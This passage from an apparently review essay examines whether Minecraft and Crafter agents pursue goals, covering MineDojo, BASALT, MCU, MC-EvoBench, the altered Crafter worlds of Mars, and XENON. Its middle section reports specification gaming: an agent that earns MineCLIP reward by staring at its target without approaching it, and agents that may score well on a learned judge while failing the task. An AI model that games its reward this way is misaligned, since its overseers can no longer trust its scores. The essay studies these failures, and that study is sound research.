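A skeptic could accept all of these results and still say that they show nothing about whether agents have goals of their own. The researchers choose the target, supply it to the network throughout the task and replace it when they want something else. STEVE-1 can also run without a goal, in which case it goes back to playing much as VPT does. An agent whose target is so easily replaced is also unlike the one Soares worries about.

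The reply is the same as for the agent that fetches wool or dirt on request. The ability to organize behavior around a target matters wherever the target comes from. Researchers can also test this ability by changing the instruction while keeping the world the same, and seeing whether the agent's actions change appropriately.

GROW provides some support for this reply. Wu and colleagues told it to kill a witch that started out of sight. It never succeeded before reward training, but afterward it succeeded in half of its attempts, turning to look for the witch and following when she moved away. The training rewarded only completed tasks, not searching, so the agent learned to search because searching led to success. Still, a habit of turning around whenever no target is visible would explain much of this, and Wu and colleagues say that their agent mainly handles single-step tasks and has no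 long-term memory.

ROCKET-2 poses a different problem for the skeptic. Its designers set its goal by outlining an object in a picture, but training apparently also led it to seek a view that matched the picture. If matching the view counts as a goal, it came from training, not instructions. But the agent needed the picture to pursue it, so this isn't evidence of a goal that would last without any input.

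Researchers could test whether an agent keeps a goal by removing the instruction partway through a task. For example, they could ask STEVE-1 for wood, then switch it to its no-goal mode while no trees are in view. If it has adopted the goal, it should keep looking for wood, at least for as long as its memory allows, and do so more often than an agent that never received the request.

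## Open-ended benchmarks and creative tasks

The tests of new targets described so far mostly use a few tasks each. Larger benchmarks offer thousands, and their designers usually call them open-ended, but the word has three meanings. It can mean that researchers have very many tasks to assign. It can mean that the tasks are too vague for a program to check the result, like building a beautiful waterfall. Or it can mean that the agent is given no task and has to set its own goals.

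### MineDojo's two kinds of task

*MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) contains more than 3,000 tasks. Of these, 1,581 are "programmatic", meaning that a program can check them from the state of the game. They involve surviving for a number of days, gathering materials, crafting tools or fighting, and they include the diamond task from the MineRL competitions. The team generated them from templates by varying the terrain, the starting items and the quantity, so many are very similar.

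The other 1,560 tasks are creative and have no simple test of success. Examples include racing on a pig and building a haunted house with a zombie inside. The team wrote 216 of the creative tasks, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated 302 with GPT-3, an early language model.

MineDojo also includes a knowledge base collected from the internet: over 730,000 narrated YouTube videos (33 years of footage), 6,735 wiki pages, and more than 340,000 Reddit posts with their comments. Fan and colleagues used only the videos in their experiments.

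### A reward learned from video

Writing a separate reward function for every task would take a great deal of work, so MineDojo trained a network called MineCLIP to provide rewards instead. STEVE-1 later used MineCLIP to represent its goals. MineCLIP learned from 640,000 pairs of short clips and what the player was saying at the time. Training raised the match score between a clip and its own words and lowered the score between a clip and words from other clips.

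To produce a reward, MineCLIP takes the agent's last 16 frames and compares them with the description of the task and with several wrong descriptions. For shearing a sheep, the wrong ones might include milking a cow. If there are N descriptions and MineCLIP gives the right one a probability P, the reward at that step is

r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

Subtracting 1/N means that the agent earns nothing when MineCLIP is only guessing.

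The agent can collect this reward again and again just by keeping a promising scene in view. With four descriptions and P at 0.7, it earns 0.45 at every step, even if it stands still. Fan and colleagues found that rewarding the match probability could produce an agent that stared at its target without approaching it. This happened with stationary targets such as a Nether portal, a gateway to another part of the game. They fixed it by rewarding only the change in the match:

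rₜ = Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁

Over an episode these rewards add up to the final P minus the initial P, so the agent gains nothing more by staring, or by looking away and back. But the new formula worked badly with animals, which move around, and the success rate for hunting a cow fell from 83.5 percent to zero. Even where the formula works, it rewards the agent only for making the view look more like the description. ROCKET-2 had a related fault when it backed away from diamond ore to match its goal picture.

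The table compares MineCLIP's reward with two alternatives on the eight programmatic tasks the team tried. The agents in the first column also received a reward for success.

| Task | MineCLIP reward | Hand-written reward | Reward for success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
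| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Fight an enderman | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |

MineCLIP's reward raised the average success rate to 37 percent, from 7 percent with the success reward alone. With hand-written rewards, the average was 45 percent. Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these rewards and MineCLIP's, but eight tasks are too few to show that the two are equally good. The tasks were also short. The agent started with the tool or weapon it needed, so it had no crafting chain to work through, and in the animal tasks the animals were nearby.

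The team tested the agent on four creative tasks. It found a Nether portal in 37 percent of attempts, found an ocean in 33 percent, dug a hole in 92 percent and laid carpet in 98 percent. None of these tasks takes much creativity, and the team used MineCLIP both to reward the agent and to score its attempts. MineCLIP's labels agreed almost perfectly with people's on 200 recorded attempts at each task. But training pushes an agent toward whatever raises the score, so the agent may learn to score well while failing in ways those recordings didn't include. MineCLIP was also much less reliable on harder tasks. On videos of house building, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that falls with both missed successes and false ones, was only 63.7 out of 100.

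The researchers then tested an agent trained on all 12 tasks on two new ones. It succeeded in 1.3 percent of attempts to hunt a pig and 1.6 percent of attempts to collect spider string, compared with 47 percent for hunting cows and 72 percent for fighting spiders. Fan and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the agent never having interacted with pigs or string. Training may also have taught it to leave pigs alone, because pigs stood among the cows and sheep as distractions, and acting on the wrong animal counted as failure.

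The agent couldn't apply its hunting skill to a new animal just by reading the name, but some of the skill did carry over. After a little more training, it hunted pigs successfully in 46 percent of attempts and collected string in 36.5 percent. Agents that started from scratch with the same amount of practice succeeded in zero and 12.5 percent, respectively.

### Vague tasks and human judges

The organizers of the MineRL BASALT competitions, held in 2021 and 2022, had people judge the agents. They set four tasks without a reward function: find a cave, make a waterfall, build an animal pen in a village, and build a village house. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021) gives the official wording. After making a beautiful waterfall, the agent had to move to a good spot and take a scenic picture of it. It had to build the house in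 the style of the village and in a suitable place, without harming the village.

Judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose which agent did better. A rating system turned thousands of these choices into scores. According to *BEDD* (2023), the 2022 judges also answered specific questions, such as which structure looked most like a house and whether the player had harmed the village. The judging took about 274 hours.

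The task descriptions contain several requirements, and a policy trained by imitation could learn to meet one without the others. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) describes a cloned policy that went up to waterfalls, presumably to photograph them, but didn't usually make one. Pouring the water is a tiny fraction of the recorded actions, so a policy can predict players' actions well without learning to pour it.

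KAIROS, the winning team in 2021, wrote much of its agent's behavior by hand. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that moved through a fixed set of stages. A network trained on about 82,000 labeled images recognized features such as caves and mountains, a cloned policy controlled the agent's walking, and scripts handled most of the rest. KAIROS was far ahead on the waterfall task, but no team made much progress on the house-building task.

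Another 2021 team trained a network to predict which of two clips was better. The network was right more than 80 percent of the time, but using it as a reward didn't visibly improve the agent. The team had generated the preferences automatically, for example by always preferring human clips to the agent's, so a network could learn to recognize human play without learning what a good waterfall is.

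In 2022 the organizers gave entrants VPT and over 600 hours of demonstrations. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report these scores, where higher is better:

| | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoUp, first place | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam, second | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Voggite, third | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
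| Cloned VPT policy | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| Lower-scoring human expert | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |

GoUp won with a method similar to KAIROS's. It used VPT to move around, separate networks to spot animals and building sites, and scripts for whatever its members could describe in code. UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the situation most like its current one and copied the player's actions until the two diverged. Voggite's agent relied more on cloning, and *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* reports that the agent made a waterfall in many of its runs. But the team had added rules by hand, including one that made the agent start climbing down the mountain after pouring the water.

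These results are weak evidence of whether agents can work out what a vague request means. Teams entered a separate agent for each task, so its builders could read the description and decide what a waterfall required. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that entrants in such competitions can usually rank high without following the organizers' intent. Partly for that reason, they gave separate research prizes, including one to the 2022 KAIROS team, whose more ambitious learning method scored below the behavioral cloning baseline.

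### MCU and its automatic judge

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) returned to assigned tasks in *MCU*, but wanted to judge vague ones automatically. They criticized MineDojo's creative tasks for including duplicates and projects too hard even for people, such as building a transport system for a whole city. Their collection has 3,452 "atomic" tasks, each defined only by its goal. For a task such as "mine stone", the language model GPT-4o sets the place, weather and starting items, and supplies whatever the agent needs. Researchers can make harder tasks by joining several with "and" or "or", or by withholding the supplies.

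GPT-4o is also the judge. It first writes criteria for the task, then looks at one frame from every 1.5 seconds of video. It gives separate scores between 0 and 1 for progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors and creativity.

Zheng and colleagues report 91.5 percent agreement with people, the average F1 score across these six aspects. They asked experienced players which of two videos was better and used only the 236 pairs where the players picked a winner. The score was 84 for task progress, the aspect closest to success, and 62 for progress on crafting tasks. MineCLIP scored 34.6 on the same comparison. GPT-4o is therefore a much better judge than MineCLIP, but the 91.5 percent average overstates how well it can tell whether an agent completed the task.

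The tested agents, GROOT, STEVE-1 and two versions of VPT, were all trained policies. The table gives their average progress on five tasks of each kind, with 30 attempts per task. These averages are recalculated from the individual task scores because several of the published averages don't match those scores.

| Kind of task | GROOT | STEVE-1 | VPT, imitation only | VPT, reward-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
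| Navigation | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Tool use | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Crafting | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Mining | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Combat | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Building | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Combined | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

The imitation-only VPT agent did best at navigation even though it received no instructions, presumably because it wandered into forests and villages during ordinary play. A high score on an assigned task can therefore just mean that the task matches what the agent does anyway. Instructions seem to matter more for mining and building, where GROOT did much better than either VPT agent.

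The reward-trained VPT agent scored 0.90 for making a crafting table from scratch but only 0.50 on the version for which MCU normally supplies planks. An agent pursuing the goal of making a table should do at least as well when it already has planks. The other three agents scored the same on both versions. The result is consistent with a learned routine that begins with collecting the first log, since this agent's training episodes always started with an empty inventory.

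The diamond tasks show a similar pattern. The agent scored 0.50 for mining a diamond from scratch but 0.15 for mining diamond ore, where MCU normally supplies a suitable pickaxe and places the ore nearby. The second task is close to giving an agent an iron pickaxe and seeing whether it goes straight for diamonds. But the judge gives partial credit, so the agent could have earned much of its 0.50 from the early steps that it does well. Zheng and colleagues also report scores without describing what the agent did. It may have gone off to chop trees, or the unfamiliar inventory may have confused it. Watching those recordings would help decide between the two explanations.

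Small changes to a task could also lower an agent's score. GROOT's average progress on six tasks fell from 0.50 to 0.36 when the researchers made the surroundings more difficult, although its score for iron ore barely changed. On the task of sleeping in a bed, GROOT scored 0.85 when the bed stood right in front of it on an empty plain. It scored 0.50 when it and the bed were inside a house, where it sometimes opened a chest or walked out. GROOT may have learned to use whatever is in front of it, or it may just be bad at recognizing beds.

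Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of starting situations in which agents practiced hunting sheep, from 100 to 10 million. Agents trained on few situations did well in those and poorly in others, and the gap closed only at about 10 million. Even then, agents didn't learn to look around when the sheep started behind them. Variety alone evidently didn't teach them to search, but reward training can produce searching, since GROW's agent turned to look for a witch that was out of sight.

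In a larger run with 150 tasks, STEVE-1 did worse on combined tasks than on single ones, probably because it handles long instructions poorly. Many of the combinations are arbitrary, such as finding a melon and mining a lodestone. To complete both parts, the agent has to be versatile and remember its instructions, but neither part is a step toward the other. The tasks that withhold supplies are more relevant to subgoals because the agent has to get the materials first.

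### Learning from experience

MineDojo, BASALT and MCU measure what an agent can do after training. *MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent improves through its own experience. The researchers let the agent practice in one world, then reset the world and the agent's inventory before the test. The agent keeps only what it has stored internally, such as written memories. Without the reset, it could appear to have improved just because it still had a good pickaxe or was near a forest.

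They compared related practice with no practice, unrelated practice, and related practice in a scrambled order. The agent in this experiment planned with a language model. The table shows the percentage of stages it completed in the new world, averaged over five runs.

| Practice beforehand | Crafting with another wood | Wooden tools | Stone tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 32 | 15 |
| Related | 40 | 20 | 5 |
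| Unrelated | 20 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Related, scrambled | 50 | 24 | 7.5 |

Related practice didn't help, and the agent did better on both kinds of tool with no practice. With only five runs per condition, the differences could easily be due to chance. Each stage also had a limit of 450 steps, or 22.5 seconds, which left little time to find a tree.

Song and colleagues separately tested several agents on 12 longer chains of tasks that the agents hadn't practiced, and all did badly. STEVE-1 completed 8.4 percent of the stages and VPT's foundation model 4.1 percent, while an agent that did nothing completed 1.5 percent. Two other agents completed about 8 percent without their language-model planners, but between 1.5 and 4.9 percent with the five planners the researchers tried. The planners may have worded instructions in ways the low-level policies handled poorly, since STEVE-1's results depend heavily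 on wording. Most runs ended before the agent had made sticks, so the benchmark can't yet show much about how these agents pursue later subgoals.

### Looking for what is out of sight

All six agents in *EviCraft* are language models that write short programs and use ready-made tools to walk and dig. They get much further along the crafting chain, so their failures provide more information about its later steps.

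To find out why the three mid-sized models got so many fewer diamonds without hidden map data, the researchers split the game into stages and tested one of the models, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, on each stage with everything it needed at the start. The model could work out what to do next but was poor at searching. Without hidden data, it completed 148 of 150 attempts at stages with nothing to find, such as crafting from materials on the surface, but only 41 of 150 at stages that involved finding something hidden, compared with 125 when it had the data.

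Doubling the game to two hours raised the model's diamond rate only from 32 to 46 percent. People did better with the same tools and limited information, finding the diamond in 22 of 30 attempts at that stage, compared with the model's 11. The search is therefore feasible, though the tools made it easier by identifying every visible block in every direction. When the researchers narrowed the view to roughly what a player sees, the model reached a diamond in 10 percent of full games.

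Poor searching could also explain the low diamond rates of DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4. If so, those rates might not distinguish an agent that searches for diamonds from one that only keeps digging.

### Goals an agent sets itself

These benchmarks are open-ended in different ways: MineDojo's programmatic tasks and MCU through the number of tasks, and BASALT and MineDojo's creative tasks through vague goals. MC-EvoBench uses a fixed list of tasks and measures whether practice carries over. In all of them, a researcher decides what the agent should achieve.

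*EviCraft* comes closest to letting the agent choose its own goals. In its second task, Discovery, agents have two hours of game time to collect as many different items as they can. The researchers set that objective, but each agent has to choose which items to pursue and in what order. The three mid-sized models scored almost the same when they had to advance through the game in a fixed sequence, because all of them got stuck looking for diamonds, but in Discovery they averaged 69, 94 and 119 kinds of item. Nearly all of the difference came from items they could make with materials from the surface.

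Voyager works in a similar way. Its language model proposes each new task, but its designers told it to discover as many different things as possible. In both systems, a sensible choice of target may simply reflect the language model's prior knowledge of Minecraft.

For the trained policies, VPT's free play is still the closest thing to a test of self-set goals. Even if VPT could take part in Discovery, its score wouldn't show whether it pursued goals of its own, because every new item counts the same. An agent that gave up on each target as soon as an easier one appeared could still score high. Researchers would learn more by noting which target an agent had begun to pursue, putting an easier one in its path, and seeing whether it later went back to the first.

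## Changed recipes, terrain and rules

The benchmarks vary the agent's goal but keep the game's rules fixed. Changing the rules tests whether an agent can still reach the same goal when its usual methods stop working.

In *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*, Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021) compare such changes to the "house rules" that families invent for Monopoly. People who know the standard game usually adapt without much trouble, but even a small change can ruin the play of an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

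### Freezing, retraining and learning during play

One way to test an agent in a changed world is to freeze its policy, so that it gets no further training and must rely on what it learned in the ordinary game and what it can remember from the current episode. If the agent finds a new route to the same goal, that is strong evidence of flexible goal pursuit. Failure is harder to interpret because the agent may have had no way of knowing about the change.

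Researchers can also retrain the agent in the changed world. This shows whether the new rules are learnable and how much practice they take, but it reveals much less about the agent's goals. The researchers still reward the same achievements, so the end stays the same whatever the policy itself pursues. Reinforcement learning can use that reward to build either a new routine or a new plan.

In the remaining design, the agent learns while it plays by changing its memory or written notes, while the network's parameters stay fixed. To succeed, the agent has to notice that something has stopped working, find out why and try something else. This comes closest to the behavior Soares has in mind, but it requires an agent that can remember its experiments. Researchers mostly use language models, which get their goals from instructions.

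Some systems mix these designs. Peng and colleagues' agent keeps a list of the game's rules and doesn't update its policy until it observes something the list doesn't predict. It then corrects the list and retrains the policy on games simulated under the corrected rules.

### Seven altered versions of Crafter

The most informative test of a trained policy under changed rules uses Crafter, the two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft. The player moves around a grid of 64 by 64 squares, sees an area of 9 by 7, and has 22 achievements to unlock, of which collecting a diamond is the hardest. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) introduced the game and described how DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, played it. After 50 million steps of training under rules that never changed, DreamerV2 built bridges across lakes, and at night it dug itself a cave and closed the entrance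 with stones.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mars*, altered three parts of Crafter: the terrain, the survival rules, and the task dependencies, meaning what each block yields and what each item requires. A program checked that every achievement was still possible. They chose seven worlds for their experiments:

| World | Some of the changes |
|---|---|
| Terrain | The player starts on sand; coal lies in grassland, iron in sand, and trees among paths |
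| Survival | Cows shoot arrows and can't be eaten; zombies are food; plants walk around |
| Tasks | Stone yields diamonds and grass yields wood; a table costs two diamonds |
| Terrain and survival | Grass blocks the way; walking on water restores health; stepping on coal is fatal |
| Terrain and tasks | Trees yield coal; stone yields either stone or wood; a table costs four stones |
| Survival and tasks | Trees yield wood or diamonds; a table costs four pieces of coal; drinking requires a sapling |
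| All three | The player starts among diamonds; stepping into water is fatal; cows stand still and shoot |

The Tasks world reverses the usual crafting order. The player has to make the iron pickaxe before the stone one, because stone now comes only from trees and cutting a tree takes an iron pickaxe. The player can start by breaking stone blocks by hand to get two diamonds for a table. Grass then provides the wood for a wooden pickaxe, which can mine iron from coal blocks. Breaking diamond blocks by hand yields coal. With wood, iron and coal, the player can make the iron pickaxe at the table and cut down a tree for stone.

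Tang, Li and colleagues trained DreamerV3 and PPO, a standard algorithm that doesn't use a world model, separately in each world for a million steps. They also tested the DreamerV3 agent trained only in ordinary Crafter in the seven worlds, without further training. An agent earns 1 point for each achievement and 0.1 for each point of health it regains, and it loses 0.1 for each point of health it loses. The table shows the average reward over 20 trials, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

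| World | PPO, trained there | DreamerV3, trained there | DreamerV3, frozen | Frozen as a share of trained there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | 1.9 | 11.5 | 11.5 | – |
| Terrain | −0.1 | 9.3 | 5.3 | 57% |
| Survival | −0.6 | 8.6 | 6.4 | 74% |
| Tasks | 2.1 | 8.8 | 3.0 | 34% |
| Terrain and survival | 0.0 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 54% |
| Terrain and tasks | −0.7 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 53% |
| Survival and tasks | −0.6 | 9.6 | 2.2 | 23% |
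| All three | 0.1 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 24% |

PPO had barely learned ordinary Crafter after a million steps, so its results in the other worlds are not very informative. DreamerV3 learned to play all of them to some extent, but earned less reward in each than in the ordinary game. The frozen agent averaged only 3.6 across the seven worlds, compared with 7.9 for the agents that had trained in them.

Without the retrained agents, we might put the frozen agent's losses down to harder worlds. The world with changed survival rules and tasks largely rules that out. Tang, Li and colleagues also calculate an overall score,

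S = exp( (1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

where sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i. The logarithm gives extra weight to improvements on rare achievements. By this measure, DreamerV3 did slightly better when it trained in that world than when it trained in ordinary Crafter, with 15.9 percent against 14.2. The frozen agent scored 2.3 percent. The world was quite learnable, but what the agent had learned in the ordinary game was of little use there.

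A frozen agent's failure in a world like this is easy to explain, because the agent was never told that a table now requires coal. The Terrain world is more telling because the recipes are unchanged and the agent can see trees and ore on the screen as usual, yet its reward fell by more than half. An agent that was seeking wood and could recognize a tree should have walked up to one wherever the tree was. The most likely explanation is that the policy searched using landmarks, such as grass near trees and stone near coal, which led it to the wrong places.

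Even this doesn't prove that the agent lacked a goal. The network may have failed to recognize a tree in unfamiliar surroundings, and a person who knew only ordinary Crafter would also begin by looking in the wrong places. Results also varied widely between trials. In the Survival world, the average was 6.4 and the standard deviation was 4.4. Tang, Li and colleagues report only totals for the frozen agent, not its behavior, so it may have searched sensibly and died early. It had also trained for only a million steps, which made it far less experienced than the DreamerV2 agent that built shelters.

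The seven worlds are hard but reasonable. After five episodes of practice, skilled Crafter players earned 16 to 18 points in them, more than DreamerV3 earned in the ordinary game, even though the players had to discover the changes themselves.

### Agents that work out the rules as they play

Tang, Li and colleagues also tested agents that used GPT-4 to choose actions from a written description of the screen. They warned the agents in the instructions that some rules differed from Minecraft's. ReAct wrote out its reasoning before acting, and Reflexion also commented on its recent mistakes. Skill Library, a simplified relative of Voyager, saved plans that had worked. The researchers' own agent, Induction from Reflection, added a step in which the model wrote down any new rules it had noticed.

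The averages below separate the three worlds with the ordinary task dependencies from the four where they changed.

| Agent | Ordinary Crafter | Tasks unchanged | Tasks changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, trained in each world | 11.5 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| DreamerV3, frozen | 11.5 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| ReAct | 7.7 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Reflexion | 6.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Skill Library | 8.0 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Induction from Reflection | 9.0 | 7.5 | 4.0 |

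Changing the tasks made little difference to an agent that could practice in the new world, but it badly reduced the performance of every agent that couldn't. The language-model agents, in particular, tended to rely on prior knowledge of games like Minecraft. Induction from Reflection never discovered that it could break a diamond block by hand, because it never tried without an iron pickaxe. Another agent correctly noted that a table required two diamonds, but its new plan still began with collecting wood for the table.

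Skill Library shows how an agent can succeed at a task and still keep a false belief about what worked. In the Tasks world, the agent's controller set out to cut a tree, accidentally picked some grass and received wood. The agent then saved "mine the tree" as a proven way to get wood and kept using it.

Researchers can also tell an agent that plays through language what the new rules are. When Tang, Li and colleagues gave ReAct the rules of the world with changed survival and tasks, its reward rose from 1.5 to 4.9, so much of its failure was due to missing knowledge. But it earned 7.9 in ordinary Crafter with that game's rules in writing, so missing knowledge didn't explain all of the difference. Its instructions listed the achievements, and it pursued them in both cases, but it planned worse when the rules contradicted what it had learned before.

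Models newer than GPT-4 are much better at this. In *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), agents played 20 text games with hidden rules, several of them absurd. In one, the player gets promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch but not for working hard. The agents played each game five or ten times, with no change to the model's parameters. Claude Opus 5.5 reached an average best score of 80.1, close to the best human player's 84.3, and its average over all attempts was higher than that player's.

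The same weaknesses persisted in milder forms. After a combination failed in a gem-making game, one agent wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. In a game about a haunted inn, an agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests, then filled them in an order that left a later guest with nowhere to stay. Li and colleagues found that keeping the full record of past attempts could work better than summarizing it into rules, because the agent could go back to the evidence when a conclusion proved wrong.

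### Altered recipes in Minecraft itself

Two projects have changed Minecraft's recipes, both to test agents built around language models. In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) replaced the names of the agent's 41 ready-made actions with letters, so that it had to learn what each one did. The agent tries an action while carrying every item it has found and notes what it uses up and what it gains. A language model guesses which items were necessary, and the agent tests each guess by leaving an item out. For example, if the model guesses that planks require both a log and a crafting table, the agent tries again without the table and rules the table out because it still gets planks.

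In ordinary Minecraft, Voyager found diamonds in two of three trials and ADAM in all three. With altered recipes, ADAM still found diamonds, but Voyager and the other comparison agents got no further than raw iron within the step limit. Voyager's success in the ordinary game evidently depended heavily on recipes its language model had learned in training. However, ADAM could start each experiment with whatever items it chose to test, an advantage no ordinary player has.

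Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, removed that advantage. Their agent, XENON, begins with a language model's guesses about what each item requires. It learns only whether each attempt succeeded or failed and, after a success, what it used up. When an attempt fails, the agent might have used the wrong ingredients or the wrong one of three actions: mining, crafting or smelting. It works out which as follows:

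1. It counts the successes S and failures F of each action for each item, and rules out an action once F ≥ S + 2.
2. If it has ruled out all three actions, it concludes that the ingredients must be wrong. For an item it has never obtained, this takes at least six failures.
3. It discards the list of ingredients and borrows a new one from items with similar names that it has already made. It also asks for larger quantities with each revision.
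4. After more than three revisions, it treats the item as one that may not exist and stops making other items depend on it. In case the item is real, it also tries collecting eight of every basic material.

Lee and colleagues used a text version of Minecraft in which the agent carries out every instruction perfectly. They changed the required ingredients, the required actions or both, at three levels of intensity. The agent's original beliefs were enough to obtain 16 of the 67 target items under the ordinary rules, but only 14, 11 and 9 at the successive levels. The score was the proportion of target items for which the agent had the correct requirements after 3,000 steps.

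XENON scored about 97 percent at every level, while the scores of all four comparison agents fell as the changes grew. The researchers also replaced parts of XENON to see which mattered. These are the results at the highest intensity:

| How the agent corrects its beliefs | Ordinary rules | Ingredients changed | Actions changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XENON's procedure for both | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
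| Procedure for ingredients, language model for actions | 93% | 93% | 12% | 12% |
| Language model for ingredients, procedure for actions | 57% | 30% | 57% | 29% |
| No correction | 46% | 13% | 19% | 11% |

XENON behaves very much as an agent pursuing a goal should. It keeps the same target, abandons methods that have stopped working and finds others. But its designers wrote the procedure behind this behavior, and the language model, the part that learned from data, did poorly when left to correct its own beliefs. The result shows that changed recipes are a fair test, since an agent can pass using only reports of success and failure, but it is weak evidence about what training produces by itself.

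XENON's score also measures how accurately the agent identifies the requirements for items, not whether it can obtain them. Under the ordinary rules in the real game, with STEVE-1 carrying out its instructions, XENON got the requirements right for only about 60 percent of the items, because STEVE-1 often failed at tasks that XENON had planned correctly. These failures give the agent misleading evidence about the rules, since it can't easily tell an impossible recipe from a failed attempt.

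No one appears to have published a test of VPT, DreamerV3 or Dreamer 4 in Minecraft with altered recipes. The nearest substitute is the test of the frozen DreamerV3 agent in Crafter, but that agent differs from the Minecraft agents in its game, controls and amount of training.

### When some trees stop giving rubber

Changing an ingredient often requires only one substitution, but other changes force an agent to rearrange several steps. The POGO task, in which the player makes a pogo stick in a modified version of Minecraft called Polycraft, provides an example. As *Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL)* (2023) describes it, the player starts in a field with five trees, chops some of them for wood, and makes planks, sticks and a tree tap. The player then places the tap on a tree that is still standing, collects rubber from it, and combines the rubber with planks and sticks.

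*NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) puts the full plan at about 60 actions, even though walking any distance counts as one. It points out that if some of the trees stop giving rubber, it matters which trees the agent chops, even though the pogo stick recipe is the same and the field may still hold everything the agent needs. An agent that routinely chops the nearest trees and taps one of the others could destroy every tree that gives rubber before it needs any. A better plan is to chop the barren trees for wood and save the rest for the tap.

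The barren trees make this task a good test of whether an agent treats wood and rubber as means to the pogo stick. The agent has to choose a tree at the start based on what it will need many steps later. It also needs a way to recognize barren trees, such as different bark or the memory of a tap that produced nothing. Without that information, even a perfect planner might chop the wrong tree.

Feeney and colleagues' NovelCraft is a collection of recordings for training systems to detect when something is new. Of its 53 modifications, 51 only add harmless objects, such as a jukebox. The two that affect play are fences that block access to trees and a kind of tree that players can harvest more efficiently. The agent in the recordings follows a program that reads the positions of all objects directly from the game. NovelCraft doesn't report how any agent coped with barren trees.

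*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) came closer with a simplified grid version of the task. Its agent follows an explicit plan for making a pogo stick, which includes extracting rubber from a tree. The researchers then add a special rubber tree and make it the only source of rubber, so the old step fails. The agent keeps the rest of its plan and uses reinforcement learning to replace the failed step, trying the new objects and actions more often than familiar ones. It practices until it reaches a state from which the plan can continue. Here, it learns to stand one block from the rubber tree and place the tap beside it, then extracts the rubber and goes back to making the pogo stick.

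The agent returns to its goal because the goal and the plan are stored separately from the learned skills, and only the skills change. VPT and DreamerV3 have no such separation, so any return to a goal has to come from the same network that produces their habits. Reinforcement learning alone also has trouble with the full POGO task. *NovelGym* (2024) shortens the task to 13 steps for such agents and starts them with the tree tap and an iron pickaxe.

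### New scenery under the old rules

Changing the terrain tests an agent less than changing the rules, because the old plan still works. Much of the terrain is also familiar to Minecraft agents. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 in a new random world every episode, so it regularly encountered forests, deserts and snowfields. VPT's training videos also came from many players' worlds. An agent may still do worse in a desert, but mainly because wood is farther away.

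There don't seem to be any published success rates by biome for either agent. Many benchmark tasks avoid variation between biomes by fixing the starting place. Cai and colleagues, for example, started GROOT's crafting-table task in the plains with planks already in the agent's inventory. A proper test would leave one biome out of training and start the agent there. It would also need a comparison agent trained in that biome, as in the Mars study, to show how much of any decline came from the biome's own difficulty.

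Hafner and colleagues withheld players' inputs for whole regions of Minecraft, but only to test Dreamer 4's world model. They trained the model on video from the Overworld, where ordinary play takes place, and from two regions that players reach through portals. The Nether is an underworld of lava and red blocks, and the End has yellow ground and black towers. The model received keypresses and mouse movements only for the Overworld, and the researchers tested whether it could still predict what an action would do in the other two.

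The model watched 320 frames of recorded play and then generated the next 16, or 0.8 seconds, from the player's actions. The researchers compared these frames with the real ones using two measures. PSNR depends on the error in each pixel, and SSIM compares local patterns of light and contrast. They expressed each result as

(m − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

where m is the model's result, m₀ is the result of a model trained with no actions at all, and m₁ is that of a model trained with actions everywhere. The model scored 76 percent on PSNR and 80 percent on SSIM. So it kept about three-quarters or more of the benefit of action labels in places where it had never had any. It did need to have seen the places themselves, because a model trained without any video of the Nether produced poor images there.

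This is impressive, but it tests prediction rather than goal pursuit, because a person chose all the actions and the model only had to show their effects. It could predict perfectly what happens when a player walks into lava without having any tendency to avoid it. The rules were also mostly familiar, since turning the mouse moves the view the same way in a red cave as in a green field. Much of the score over 0.8 seconds probably depends on such movements.

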